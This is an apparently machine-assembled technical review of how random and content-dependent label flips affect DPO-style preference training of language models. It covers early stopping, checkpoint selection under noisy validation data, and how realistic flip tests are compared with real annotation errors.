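Neural networks can memorize a whole dataset even when its labels are random. In 2017, Devansh Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn simple, general patterns first and only later fit the labels that contradict them. Many methods for noisy labels build on that finding, as *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes. In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved that, for large networks and suitably structured data, the first few steps of training fit only the correct labels. Fitting the wrong ones takes many more steps because the parameters have to move far from their starting point.

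*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports when small networks begin to memorize wrong labels. With 40 percent of the training labels corrupted, a network trained for five passes through the data predicted the correct label for 96 percent of the corrupted examples. Across noise levels, test accuracy peaked between passes 3 and 6, and memorization began around passes 10 to 12. After 200 passes, the networks had memorized at least 96 percent of the wrong labels.

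DPO's loss suggests a similar order. At the first step every pair has a slope of size 0.5, so the correct labels, being the majority, set the direction of the update on any feature that many pairs share. As the policy learns the shared preference, the slopes of the correct pairs shrink and those of the flipped pairs grow. At a flip rate of 20 percent and a margin of 2, the correct pairs contribute 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.10 to the average slope and the flipped pairs contribute 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.18 in the other direction. The two contributions cancel where the margin equals log((1 − ε)/ε), the ceiling on the log-odds at flip rate ε. Beyond that point, the policy can lower its training loss only by telling individual pairs apart, which in practice means memorizing their labels.

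The ceiling on the margin is lower at high flip rates, so the pressure to memorize should start sooner. A small β should delay it, because the policy has to shift the log-probability gap further to reach the same margin. At 40 percent flips, the ceiling is 0.41, and reaching it takes a shift of 4.1 at β = 0.1 and 41 at β = 0.01.

Networks sometimes memorize wrong labels before they fit the correct ones, the reverse of the usual order. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports this on both modular arithmetic and images of handwritten digits. Its experiments used the whole dataset at every training step, whereas DPO runs use small batches. However, the proposed cause, that a wrong label can produce a larger gradient than a correct one, does apply to DPO.

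Memorizing wrong labels doesn't always do harm, either. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models were trained on sums, some of which had wrong answers. The models first learned to add, and by step 4,000 they gave the right answer to nearly all the mislabeled sums. They later memorized the wrong answers, but were still almost perfect on new sums at the end of training.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) provides the closest theory for preference training. It studies runs that end while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, and assumes that the prompts form two groups with opposite preferences. If the groups are well separated and the data plentiful, DPO, IPO and SLiC all rank almost every new pair correctly, even at flip rates close to one half. Under these conditions, plain DPO needs no correction for random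 flips if training stops soon enough. If the groups overlap more, the same accuracy requires many more pairs. The theorem concerns the ranking of two fixed one-token answers, so it doesn't cover the quality of generated text.

### IMDb: reward every 200 steps

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues recorded mean reward throughout their IMDb test with 40 percent flips:

| Step | DPO, clean labels | DPO | cDPO | IPO | SLiC | rDPO |
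|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 600 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Stopping DPO at its best checkpoint would narrow its final gap to rDPO from 0.11 to 0.06. cDPO, IPO and SLiC also scored highest at step 200, and an earlier checkpoint might have scored higher. This comparison favors early stopping because it uses the same gold model to choose the checkpoint and score the result.

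Repeated exposure to wrong labels can't explain DPO's drop to 0.72 at step 400. One pass takes 625 steps, so the policy had not trained on any pair twice. It could have trained on the same review in up to three pairs, since the four reviews for each prompt form six pairs. But DPO then recovered to 0.88 and stayed there during the second pass, when memorization should have become easier. Instability in a single run seems a more likely cause, though only more seeds could confirm it.

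rDPO held its score even though its unbounded loss keeps pushing on memorized labels. The run of 1.6 passes may have been too short for that to matter. When Fujisawa and colleagues trained for three passes at the same flip rate, rDPO scored below 0.942.

### HH: accuracy within one pass

Wu and colleagues plotted preference accuracy against training steps on HH at different flip rates. Dr. DPO's accuracy rose faster than DPO's and was already higher early in training. Early stopping would therefore not remove Dr. DPO's lead in accuracy, although it might change its lead in win rate.

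That early lead must come from how the two losses treat pairs once their margins differ. At the first step, all margins are 0, so Dr. DPO weights every pair equally and has the same gradient as DPO. We can't tell from the curves whether Dr. DPO also resists memorization from repeated passes over the data, because training on HH lasted only one pass.

### UltraFeedback: one pass or two

Luo and colleagues measured win rates after one and two passes, always against clean-label DPO trained for two. The table gives the win rate after one pass and the number of points that the two-pass result adds:

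| Method | 10% flips, one pass | 20% flips, one pass | 30% flips, one pass | 10% flips, gain | 20% flips, gain | 30% flips, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 33.6 | 30.1 | 26.4 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 8.1 |
| cDPO | 32.7 | 29.5 | 25.7 | 11.2 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| rDPO | 34.1 | 30.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 | 13.2 |
| PLC-DPO | 44.8 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| RW-DPO | 46.2 | 40.1 | 31.6 | 7.2 | 13.6 | 23.5 |

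Averaged over the three flip rates, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO scored about 39 percent after one pass, and the other methods scored 29 to 30 percent. All the methods scored higher after two passes, even with 30 percent of the labels flipped. If DPO memorized wrong labels in the second pass, the harm was smaller than the benefit of what else it learned. The low β of 0.01 may have helped by delaying memorization.

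Flipping labels reduced what DPO gained from the second pass, while PLC-DPO and RW-DPO gained more from it as the flip rate rose. If we convert the win rates to a common opponent, PLC-DPO would win about 61 percent of comparisons with DPO after one pass and 54 percent after two when no labels are flipped. At 30 percent flips, it would win about 57 percent after one pass and 69 percent after two. So PLC-DPO mainly learns faster than DPO on the published labels, but with many flips most of its advantage appears in the second pass.

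One explanation is that wrong labels harm DPO more in the second pass. Another is that methods that correct individual pairs need a trained policy to detect wrong labels. The share of RW-DPO's flags that were correct rose from 17–42 percent after one pass to 24–50 percent after two, depending on the flip rate. Luo and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 for one pass and 0.85 for two, which may explain part of that rise. Because the cut-offs differ, RW-DPO's two scores don't come from the same training run.

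These results rule out the end of the first pass as a good stopping point in this setup. They can't show whether DPO peaked during the second pass or would have declined in a third.

Cho and colleagues trained every method for a single pass, so their win rates can't show whether any method would have done better if training had stopped earlier or later.

### When stopping helps without flips

Early stopping can also rescue a run whose problem has little to do with wrong labels. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs, chosen because a reward model or a small DPO-trained model clearly agreed with their labels. With β = 0.01 and two passes over the data, the models answered most questions normally but sometimes produced repeated or chaotic tokens, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell by more than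 10 points.

In the Mistral run, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell from −400 to −1,400 and that of the rejected answers from −600 to −4,600. The gap widened by 3,000, which at β = 0.01 is a margin of 30. The policy had become extremely confident about the pairs even though the chosen answers were now far less probable. Either stopping after one pass or lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ avoided the problem.

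A small β and a second pass don't always cause this collapse. Luo and colleagues also trained DPO with β = 0.01 for two passes, and their models improved. But the example shows why a benefit from early stopping in a flip test wouldn't prove that DPO had been memorizing flipped labels. An experimenter could check by stopping clean-label DPO at the same step. If early stopping helped just as much there, the flips would not explain the benefit.

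### Choosing a checkpoint without clean labels

Someone training on noisy preferences usually has no clean labels for deciding when to stop. They can still rank checkpoints by preference accuracy on held-out pairs with randomly flipped labels. Random flips at rate ε leave the expected ranking unchanged but shrink the expected accuracy differences between checkpoints by a factor of 1 − 2ε.

Suppose one checkpoint is 2 points more accurate than another, and the two rank the answers differently in 10 percent of pairs. For this difference to equal two standard errors, the experimenter needs:

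| Flip rate in held-out labels | Expected difference in accuracy | Held-out pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 points | about 1,000 |
| 20% | 1.2 points | about 2,800 |
| 40% | 0.4 points | about 25,000 |

The last figure is larger than the entire training set in Luo and colleagues' test.

Research on image classification is mixed on whether noisy validation data can guide early stopping. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues on theoretical grounds for using even a small noisy validation set to select models and stop training. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022), however, reports a very low correlation between accuracy on small noisy validation sets and accuracy on clean test data. Noisy validation accuracy ranks models correctly on average, but a small sample can easily misrank them. *Noisy Early Stopping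 for Noisy Labels* (2024) found that stopping when noisy validation accuracy began to fall worked on standard image datasets, including some with non-uniform noise.

There is no such guarantee when errors depend on the content. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) describes a test on an image dataset in which 40 percent of the labels were wrong and the errors depended on the image. One classifier was correct on 69.9 percent of images but agreed with only 45.9 percent of the noisy labels. Choosing a classifier by its accuracy on the noisy labels would have meant rejecting this one for a worse one. In preference data, a bias toward long answers could lead to the choice of a worse checkpoint in the same way.

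Log-loss on held-out pairs can favor the worse checkpoint even when the flips are random. Flipping a correct label with probability ε raises a pair's expected loss by εm, where m is the checkpoint's margin in favor of the correct response, so confidence is penalized. Suppose an early checkpoint has a margin of 1 on every pair and a later one has a margin of 3. On clean labels their losses are 0.31 and 0.05, so the later checkpoint is better. With 40 percent flips, the expected losses are 0.71 and 1.25, so the early one looks better. An experimenter who knows ε can correct for this by scoring every method's checkpoints with rDPO's loss, which on average equals the clean log-loss. The correction adds variance, so it needs more held-out pairs.

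For a chatbot, the larger problem is that choosing a checkpoint by accuracy can select the wrong one, even when the held-out labels are clean. In Luo and colleagues' test with 30 percent flips, PLC-DPO's accuracy on unflipped held-out labels fell from 64.1 percent after one pass to 61.0 after two, while its win rate rose from 32.6 percent to 54.0. Choosing by accuracy would have favored the one-pass model for every method except cDPO. It would also have reduced PLC-DPO's lead over DPO from almost 20 points to 6, but only because both models wrote worse answers after one pass than after two.

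Validation by win rate avoids this mismatch if the validation prompts differ from those in the final test, but it takes more resources and can favor checkpoints that suit the judge's biases. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) proposes tracking how much a classifier's predictions on the training set change and stopping at a local minimum, which takes fewer resources. A DPO run of one to three passes may be too short to show a clear minimum.

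*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports three test accuracies for each method: the best at any point in training, the average over the last few passes, and the accuracy at the checkpoint chosen using a noisy validation set. A DPO flip test could report win rates in the same three ways. Golden HH would be a good dataset for this test because memorization is the most likely reason for DPO's collapse there.

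## Do random flips at 20 to 40 percent resemble real label errors?

A flip test is useful only if random flips resemble the errors in ordinary preference data, and they differ in both rate and pattern. Published labels already contain errors, so flipping another 20 to 40 percent probably makes them much worse. Random flips are also equally likely to affect any pair, whereas real annotators disagree most when the answers are of similar quality and may share biases, such as a preference for long answers. When errors depend on the content of the answers, some losses that outperform DPO under random flips lose much or all of their advantage.

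### Where the figure of 20 to 40 percent comes from

A common source for the claim that 20 to 40 percent of preference labels are wrong is a table that Gao and colleagues compiled from earlier papers:

| Who or what chose the labels | Data | Rate in percent |
|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench | 19–37 |
| Language model | MT-Bench | 15–34 |
| Language model | Chatbot Arena | 22–36 |
| Language model | TL;DR | 22 |
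| Language model | HH | about 28–30 |
| Language model | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41 |
| Reward model | TL;DR | 21–27 |
| Reward model | Stanford Human Preferences | 26 |
| Reward model | WebGPT | 35 |
| Reward model | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37 |

Only one of the ten entries concerns labels from people. The other nine show how often a model disagreed with reference labels, which can also be wrong. The 28 to 30 percent disagreement on HH includes cases where the human label was wrong.

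### Why disagreement is not a flip rate

Suppose two sources of labels make independent errors at rates e₁ and e₂. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens at the rate

e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

A disagreement rate of 29 percent on HH could mean that the people were always right and the model was wrong on 29 percent of pairs, or the reverse. If both were equally reliable and made errors independently, each would be wrong on about 18 percent of pairs. By the same calculation, disagreement of 20 to 40 percent implies error rates of only 11 to 28 percent.

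The disagreement rate between people and models understates label errors when both make the same mistakes. For example, if both favor long answers, they agree on wrong labels.

Annotators can also disagree without anyone making a mistake, and the disagreement rate alone can't separate honest differences from errors. Gao and colleagues' settings suggest that honest differences could account for much of the supposed noise. In one of their simulations, the annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, with the gold reward differences divided by a constant γ. At γ = 1, where the differences are unchanged, interpolating between their listed settings gives a noise rate of about 21 percent on TL;DR and 29 percent on HH, close to the 22 percent and 28 to 30 percent in the table. The match may be partly luck, since the simulation compared answers from their SFT model and the gold scores may not be on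 the right scale. But if the scale is right, more than a fifth of labels would favor the lower-scoring answer even if no annotator made a mistake.

The closest thing to an audit of UltraFeedback is the comparison by Cho and colleagues, in which the Skywork reward model disagreed with 22.9 percent of the held-out labels. If Skywork and GPT-4, which produced the labels, were equally reliable and made independent errors, each would be wrong about 13 percent of the time. Neither this estimate nor the 18 percent for HH is a measured error rate. Measuring one would require experts to relabel a sample of pairs.

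GPT-4 itself gave similar scores to the two responses in many UltraFeedback pairs. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Yifan Xu and colleagues removed training pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, which left 42,400 of 61,100. Calling a label right or wrong makes little sense for the removed 31 percent.

People also disagree often. In the part of the MultiPref dataset that Cho and colleagues analyzed, annotators were unanimous on 42 percent of 10,461 pairs. Their preferences diverged on 46 percent, and for the other 12 percent, most annotators called the pair a tie.

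### What happens when flips are added to natural noise

If a share η of the published labels is wrong and an experimenter then flips labels at random with probability ε, the total share of wrong labels is

η(1 − ε) + (1 − η)ε

The first term counts errors that the experimenter left alone, and the second counts correct labels that the experimenter flipped. The formula holds even if the original errors depend on content, provided that the injected flips are random. The totals, in percent, are:

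| Natural noise | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 18 | 26 | 34 | 42 |
| 15% | 15 | 22 | 29 | 36 | 43 |
| 25% | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 |

A researcher who believes that a quarter of HH's labels are wrong doesn't need to inject flips to test a method at that noise rate. Flipping 25 percent of the labels at random would raise the total to 37.5 percent. At a flip rate of 40 percent, the total is 42 to 45 percent if natural noise is between 10 and 25 percent, so it depends far more on the experimenter's flips than on the annotators' errors.

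The results without injected flips are therefore the closest to ordinary use, and the robust methods' leads over DPO are much smaller there. These are differences in win rate, in points:

| Method | Data and model | Lead with no flips | Lead at highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | HH, Pythia-2.8B | 2.3 | 12.7 (40%) |
| UDPO | HH, Llama-3.2-3B | 5.4 | 15.8 (40%) |
| UDPO | HH, Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.0 | 14.8 (40%) |
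| ROPO | UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | 0.5 | 5.0 (40%) |
| ROPO | UltraFeedback, Llama-2-7B | 8.4 | 12.7 (40%) |
| PLC-DPO | UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.8 | 19.5 (30%) |
| RW-DPO | UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.8 | 20.6 (30%) |

The median lead over plain DPO is about 4 points without flips and about 15 at the highest flip rate. Someone choosing a loss for published labels should expect a lead of about 4 points. Not all of that may come from correcting errors, since plain DPO with better settings might gain some of it too.

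### Errors that average out

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise at the same overall rate, using gold reward models for TL;DR and HH:

- **Random noise** means ordinary random flips.
- **Stochastic noise** is the Bradley–Terry simulation with γ. Close pairs get wrong labels often and clear pairs rarely.
- **Gaussian noise** adds an independent random error to each answer's gold score and prefers the answer with the higher total. It imitates an imperfect reward model.

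At equal rates, the three types of noise harmed plain DPO to a similar degree, with no significant difference in win rate. Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate of noise matters rather than its type. This is surprising because one would expect errors on close pairs to do less harm. One possible reason is that both answers in each pair came from the same SFT model, so many pairs were close and even random flips mostly affected close pairs.

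Gao and colleagues' conclusion may not extend to biased annotators. In all three simulations, the better answer is still more likely to win because the added errors favor neither answer. Gaussian noise depends on the answers' scores, but it doesn't systematically reward any trait, such as length, that a policy could learn. They also tested only one kind of noise at a time, whereas real data may mix several.

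The effect of filtering out errors depended heavily on the type of noise. Filtering discarded pairs for which the gold model's preference probability fell below a threshold, and training used the rest. With stochastic or Gaussian noise, a threshold of 0.8 improved the win rate at every noise rate on both tasks, although it removed more than half of the data. With random noise, filtering didn't help. A threshold of 0.99 hurt performance with every kind of noise because too little data remained.

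The reason is visible in how the errors are distributed. This table uses the γ that gives 20 percent stochastic noise on TL;DR:

| Gold model's preference probability | Wrong labels, stochastic noise | Wrong labels, random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 39% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 18% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 4% | 20% |

Dropping close pairs removes the labels most likely to be wrong under stochastic noise, but under random noise it only shrinks the dataset and leaves the share of wrong labels unchanged. A test with random flips would therefore make filtering look useless even if it worked well on ordinary errors. Gao and colleagues did give filtering an advantage, though, because they filtered with the gold model itself, while in practice a developer would have to use a less accurate model.

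### Errors that change which answer looks better

Random flips below 50 percent leave the better answer ahead on average. But if the flip probability depends on the pair, it can exceed 50 percent for some pairs even when the overall rate is low. Suppose 70 percent of careful annotators would prefer the shorter answer in a pair, but a bias toward length reverses 60 percent of the labels for that pair. The shorter answer then wins 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46 percent of the time. Collecting more labels with the same bias would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

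A bias can also teach a policy the wrong general rule. Take 100 pairs in which the better answer is longer in 70 and shorter in 30. Suppose the annotators label every pair correctly except for 20 of those 30, where they choose the longer answer by mistake. The table shows how many labels each rule would match, compared with random flips at the same rate:

| Rule | 20 errors favoring longer answers | 20 random flips (expected) |
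|---|---|---|
| Prefer the better answer | 80 | 80 |
| Prefer the longer answer | 90 | 62 |

Quality explains the labels best under random flips, but length explains them best under the length bias. With that bias, a policy that adopts the length rule contradicts only 10 labels, all of them correct. A loss that gives less weight to labels that contradict the policy would therefore down-weight those 10 and strengthen the bias.

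Luo and colleagues describe an extreme case for their simulated setting, in which labels are flipped wherever the true preference disagrees with some other rule. The labels then follow the other rule wherever preferences are clear. DPO moves toward that rule, and RW-DPO, which starts from the DPO fit, stays near it.

Cho, Kim and Kim tested a length bias on HH with Pythia-2.8B. They selected pairs to flip by answer length, so that the corrupted labels favored shorter answers. The preference accuracies on the test set, in percent, were:

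| Flip rate | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

Dr. DPO was 10 points ahead of DPO at a flip rate of 10 percent but 5 points behind at 20 percent and 7 behind at 40, whereas with random flips it had stayed ahead at every rate. From 20 percent on, it ranked answers less accurately than guessing would. A likely explanation is that the policy learned to prefer short answers, and Dr. DPO then gave little weight to the correct labels that contradicted this preference. This can happen easily on HH because even without flips these methods match only about two thirds of the test labels, so a simple length rule doesn't have to fit many labels to compete with what the policy can learn about quality.

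GAPO held up better, but at 40 percent flips it only tied with DPO. DPO's accuracy is erratic, falling almost 12 points at 10 percent flips and then recovering slightly, so a second seed might change some of the gaps. The injected bias is also unusual, since the better-known bias is toward longer answers. If HH already contained a bias toward longer answers, these flips would partly offset it.

### Flips that follow a learned rule

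Xu and colleagues ran the broadest test of content-dependent flips. They used a logistic model to compute each pair's flip probability from its features. The features they describe are the answers' lengths, log-probabilities and DPO rewards, including the differences between the two answers. They trained the model until the share of pairs with a flip probability of at least 0.8 was close to the target flip rate, then flipped those pairs. Given the features, the flips are not random, because every pair past the threshold has the wrong label.

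Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), uses the same noisy-label probability as RW-DPO, but a logistic model predicts each pair's flip probability from its features. Training alternates between the policy and the flip model. If the predicted probability exceeds one half, the policy trains on the reversed label. These are the results for Pythia-1B, in percent, with DeepSeek-V3 comparing the policies' answers with the SFT model's:

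| Data | Method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 20% | Accuracy, 40% | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 20% | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 | 67.0 | 56.4 | 64.4 |
| | cDPO | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 | 66.7 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| | rDPO | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| | ROPO | 70.8 | 58.9 | 54.1 | 66.8 | 65.6 | 67.3 |
| | FA-DPO | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 66.9 | 66.9 | 69.8 |
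| Golden HH | DPO | 98.9 | 83.5 | 58.6 | 87.0 | 30.0 | 26.9 |
| | cDPO | 99.2 | 82.5 | 60.9 | 88.4 | 62.3 | 49.1 |
| | rDPO | 96.8 | 87.8 | 56.8 | 77.3 | 53.6 | 54.1 |
| | ROPO | 98.8 | 82.9 | 62.0 | 70.5 | 54.3 | 49.2 |
| | FA-DPO | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.8 | 88.7 | 82.9 | 78.6 |

With 40 percent random flips, rDPO's accuracy was at least 84 percent in both of Kong and colleagues' tests, but on Golden HH it was only 56.8 percent, slightly below DPO's. The models differ, but a correction that assumes the same flip rate for every pair can't undo flips that are certain for some pairs and absent for others. rDPO's win rate on Golden HH was still 27 points above DPO's, so it prevented some of the damage to the generated text.

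On UltraFeedback, win rate again didn't track accuracy. With 40 percent flips, DPO ranked held-out pairs hardly better than chance, yet it won 64.4 percent of comparisons with the SFT model, more than at 20 percent flips. Training on flipped labels may have given the policy some trait that the judge favored. The runs with no flips used all 61,100 training pairs, while the others used only the 42,400 clearer ones, so the drop from the first column isn't due to flips alone.

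The results were simpler for larger models, where FA-DPO clearly beat the other methods. With 40 percent flips on UltraFeedback and GPT-4o as judge, Llama-3.1-8B won 56.1 percent of comparisons after DPO and 68.5 percent after FA-DPO. Mistral-7B won 35.4 and 59.0 percent, respectively. At this flip rate, cDPO, rDPO and ROPO never beat DPO by more than 1.3 points, and ROPO was almost 6 points worse than DPO with Llama.

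FA-DPO had an advantage in these tests because Xu and colleagues gave its flip model the length features, which were some of the features used to generate the flips. They withheld the others to make the match imperfect, but a developer facing an unknown bias wouldn't know which features to include. Without injected flips, FA-DPO's win rate was about the same as DPO's on UltraFeedback and 1.7 points higher on Golden HH, so its large gains may depend on strong errors that its flip model can describe.

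It also depends on the policy learning something correct before it learns the bias. Xu and colleagues normally train the flip model first, using what the policy has learned early in training. With 20 percent flips on Golden HH, skipping this warm-up lowered accuracy from 97–99 percent to 77–85 percent, depending on how often training switched between the two models.

### Close calls and ties

Errors on nearly equal answers may be common, but they appear to do little harm to rankings. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested such errors in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, using UltraFeedback's original rankings of four answers per prompt. Near-tie corruption swaps the two neighboring answers with the closest scores, while top-rank corruption moves a lower-ranked answer to first place. They trained on the corrupted rankings and measured Kendall's τ on clean ones. Kendall's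 τ is 1 if two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Training rankings | DPO, Qwen3-0.6B | DPO, Qwen3-8B | Listwise loss, Qwen3-8B | Robust listwise loss, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.298 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Near-tie errors in 40% | 0.266 | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
| Near-tie errors in all | 0.261 | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Top-rank errors in 40% | 0.244 | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
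| Top-rank errors in all | 0.036 | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

The listwise loss extends the Bradley–Terry model to whole rankings, and the robust version mixes in 5 percent of the loss for the ranking that is least plausible under the policy. Near-tie errors in every ranking lowered DPO's τ with Qwen3-8B from 0.316 to 0.281, which means it ordered about 64 percent of answer pairs correctly instead of 66. Top-rank errors in every ranking left DPO almost unable to rank the answers.

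The two corruptions introduce different numbers of errors, which explains part of the contrast. Four answers form six pairs, and a near-tie swap reverses one of them, while moving an answer to first place reverses between one and three. Still, the result suggests that a noise rate means little unless we know which answers the errors affect. The robust loss helped most against top-rank errors, but doubling its worst-case share to 10 percent lowered τ from 0.146 to 0.076, below the ordinary listwise loss's τ.

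When two answers are exactly equal, neither label is wrong, but DPO still learns a preference from whichever label the pair has. A flip test can't make this problem worse, because a label that is already a coin toss remains one after a random flip. Cho and colleagues therefore tested ties separately by replacing up to 30 percent of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose answers had equal scores. They compared PLC-DPO and RE-PO with DPO trained on the same data and averaged the win rates over three sets of prompts:

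| Share of tied pairs added | RE-PO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 58.3 |
| 5% | 45.1 | 60.7 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 59.7 |
| 20% | 51.3 | 64.4 |
| 30% | 51.6 | 68.5 |

PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. DPO trained on the same tied pairs, so its own decline may account for part of the growth.

PLC-DPO's "tied" state is probably not the main reason for its success. When Cho and colleagues applied a model trained without added ties to the 30 percent dataset, the average "tied" weight was 0.094 on the added ties and 0.084 on other pairs. The average "flipped" weight differed more, at 0.194 on the added ties and 0.127 on other pairs. Mixing in the reversed label also reduces a tied pair's effect on training, so a method can limit the harm without identifying the pair as tied. In a separate experiment without added ties, removing the "tied" state lowered the average win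 rate only from 59.0 to 57.6 percent.

The "tied" weight rises slightly with human disagreement. On MultiPref it averaged 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for divided ones and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie.

### Are random flips still a useful minimum check?

Gao and colleagues found that filtering failed with random noise but helped when errors clustered on close pairs, so a developer who required success on random flips would have rejected a useful remedy. This contradicts the argument that tolerating random flips is a minimum requirement because real errors are harder to handle, and a method that fails on random flips will also fail on real errors.

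cDPO is another, less consistent counterexample. It did worse than DPO in Luo and colleagues' test with 20 percent random flips on UltraFeedback. With Xu and colleagues' content-dependent flips at the same rate, its win rate was almost 10 points above DPO's with Pythia-1B, although only about 2 points above it with the larger models.

Passing the random test doesn't guarantee success elsewhere either. The table compares leads over DPO in preference accuracy, in points:

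| Method | Data and flip rate | Random flips | Content-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | HH, 20% | +1.3 | −5.1 |
| Dr. DPO | HH, 40% | +1.8 | −7.1 |
| GAPO | HH, 20% | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| GAPO | HH, 40% | +2.8 | 0.0 |
| cDPO | Golden HH, 40% | +12.4 | +2.2 |
| rDPO | Golden HH, 40% | +37.3 | −1.8 |

The HH rows use the same model for both kinds of flips. The Golden HH rows use different models, Llama-2-7B for random flips and Pythia-1B for content-dependent flips, so only the large changes in those rows are informative.

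Random flips are a good check of a narrower claim, that a method works under the kind of noise it assumes. rDPO and UDPO assume that flips are random, so failure under random flips would suggest a mistake in the code, poor settings or a gap between the theory and actual training. Random flips can also show whether a method applies its corrections to the right pairs.

A weakness of the content-dependent tests is that the experimenters invented the errors. A real annotator who favors long answers doesn't reverse every label past a fixed threshold. Datasets with several human judgments per pair, such as MultiPref, allow a more realistic test. An experimenter could train each method on one annotator's label per pair and evaluate it on new pairs against the majority of the other annotators. The training labels would then contain real people's slips, close calls and personal biases. A bias shared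 by most annotators would still go undetected, because it would also affect the majority's labels.
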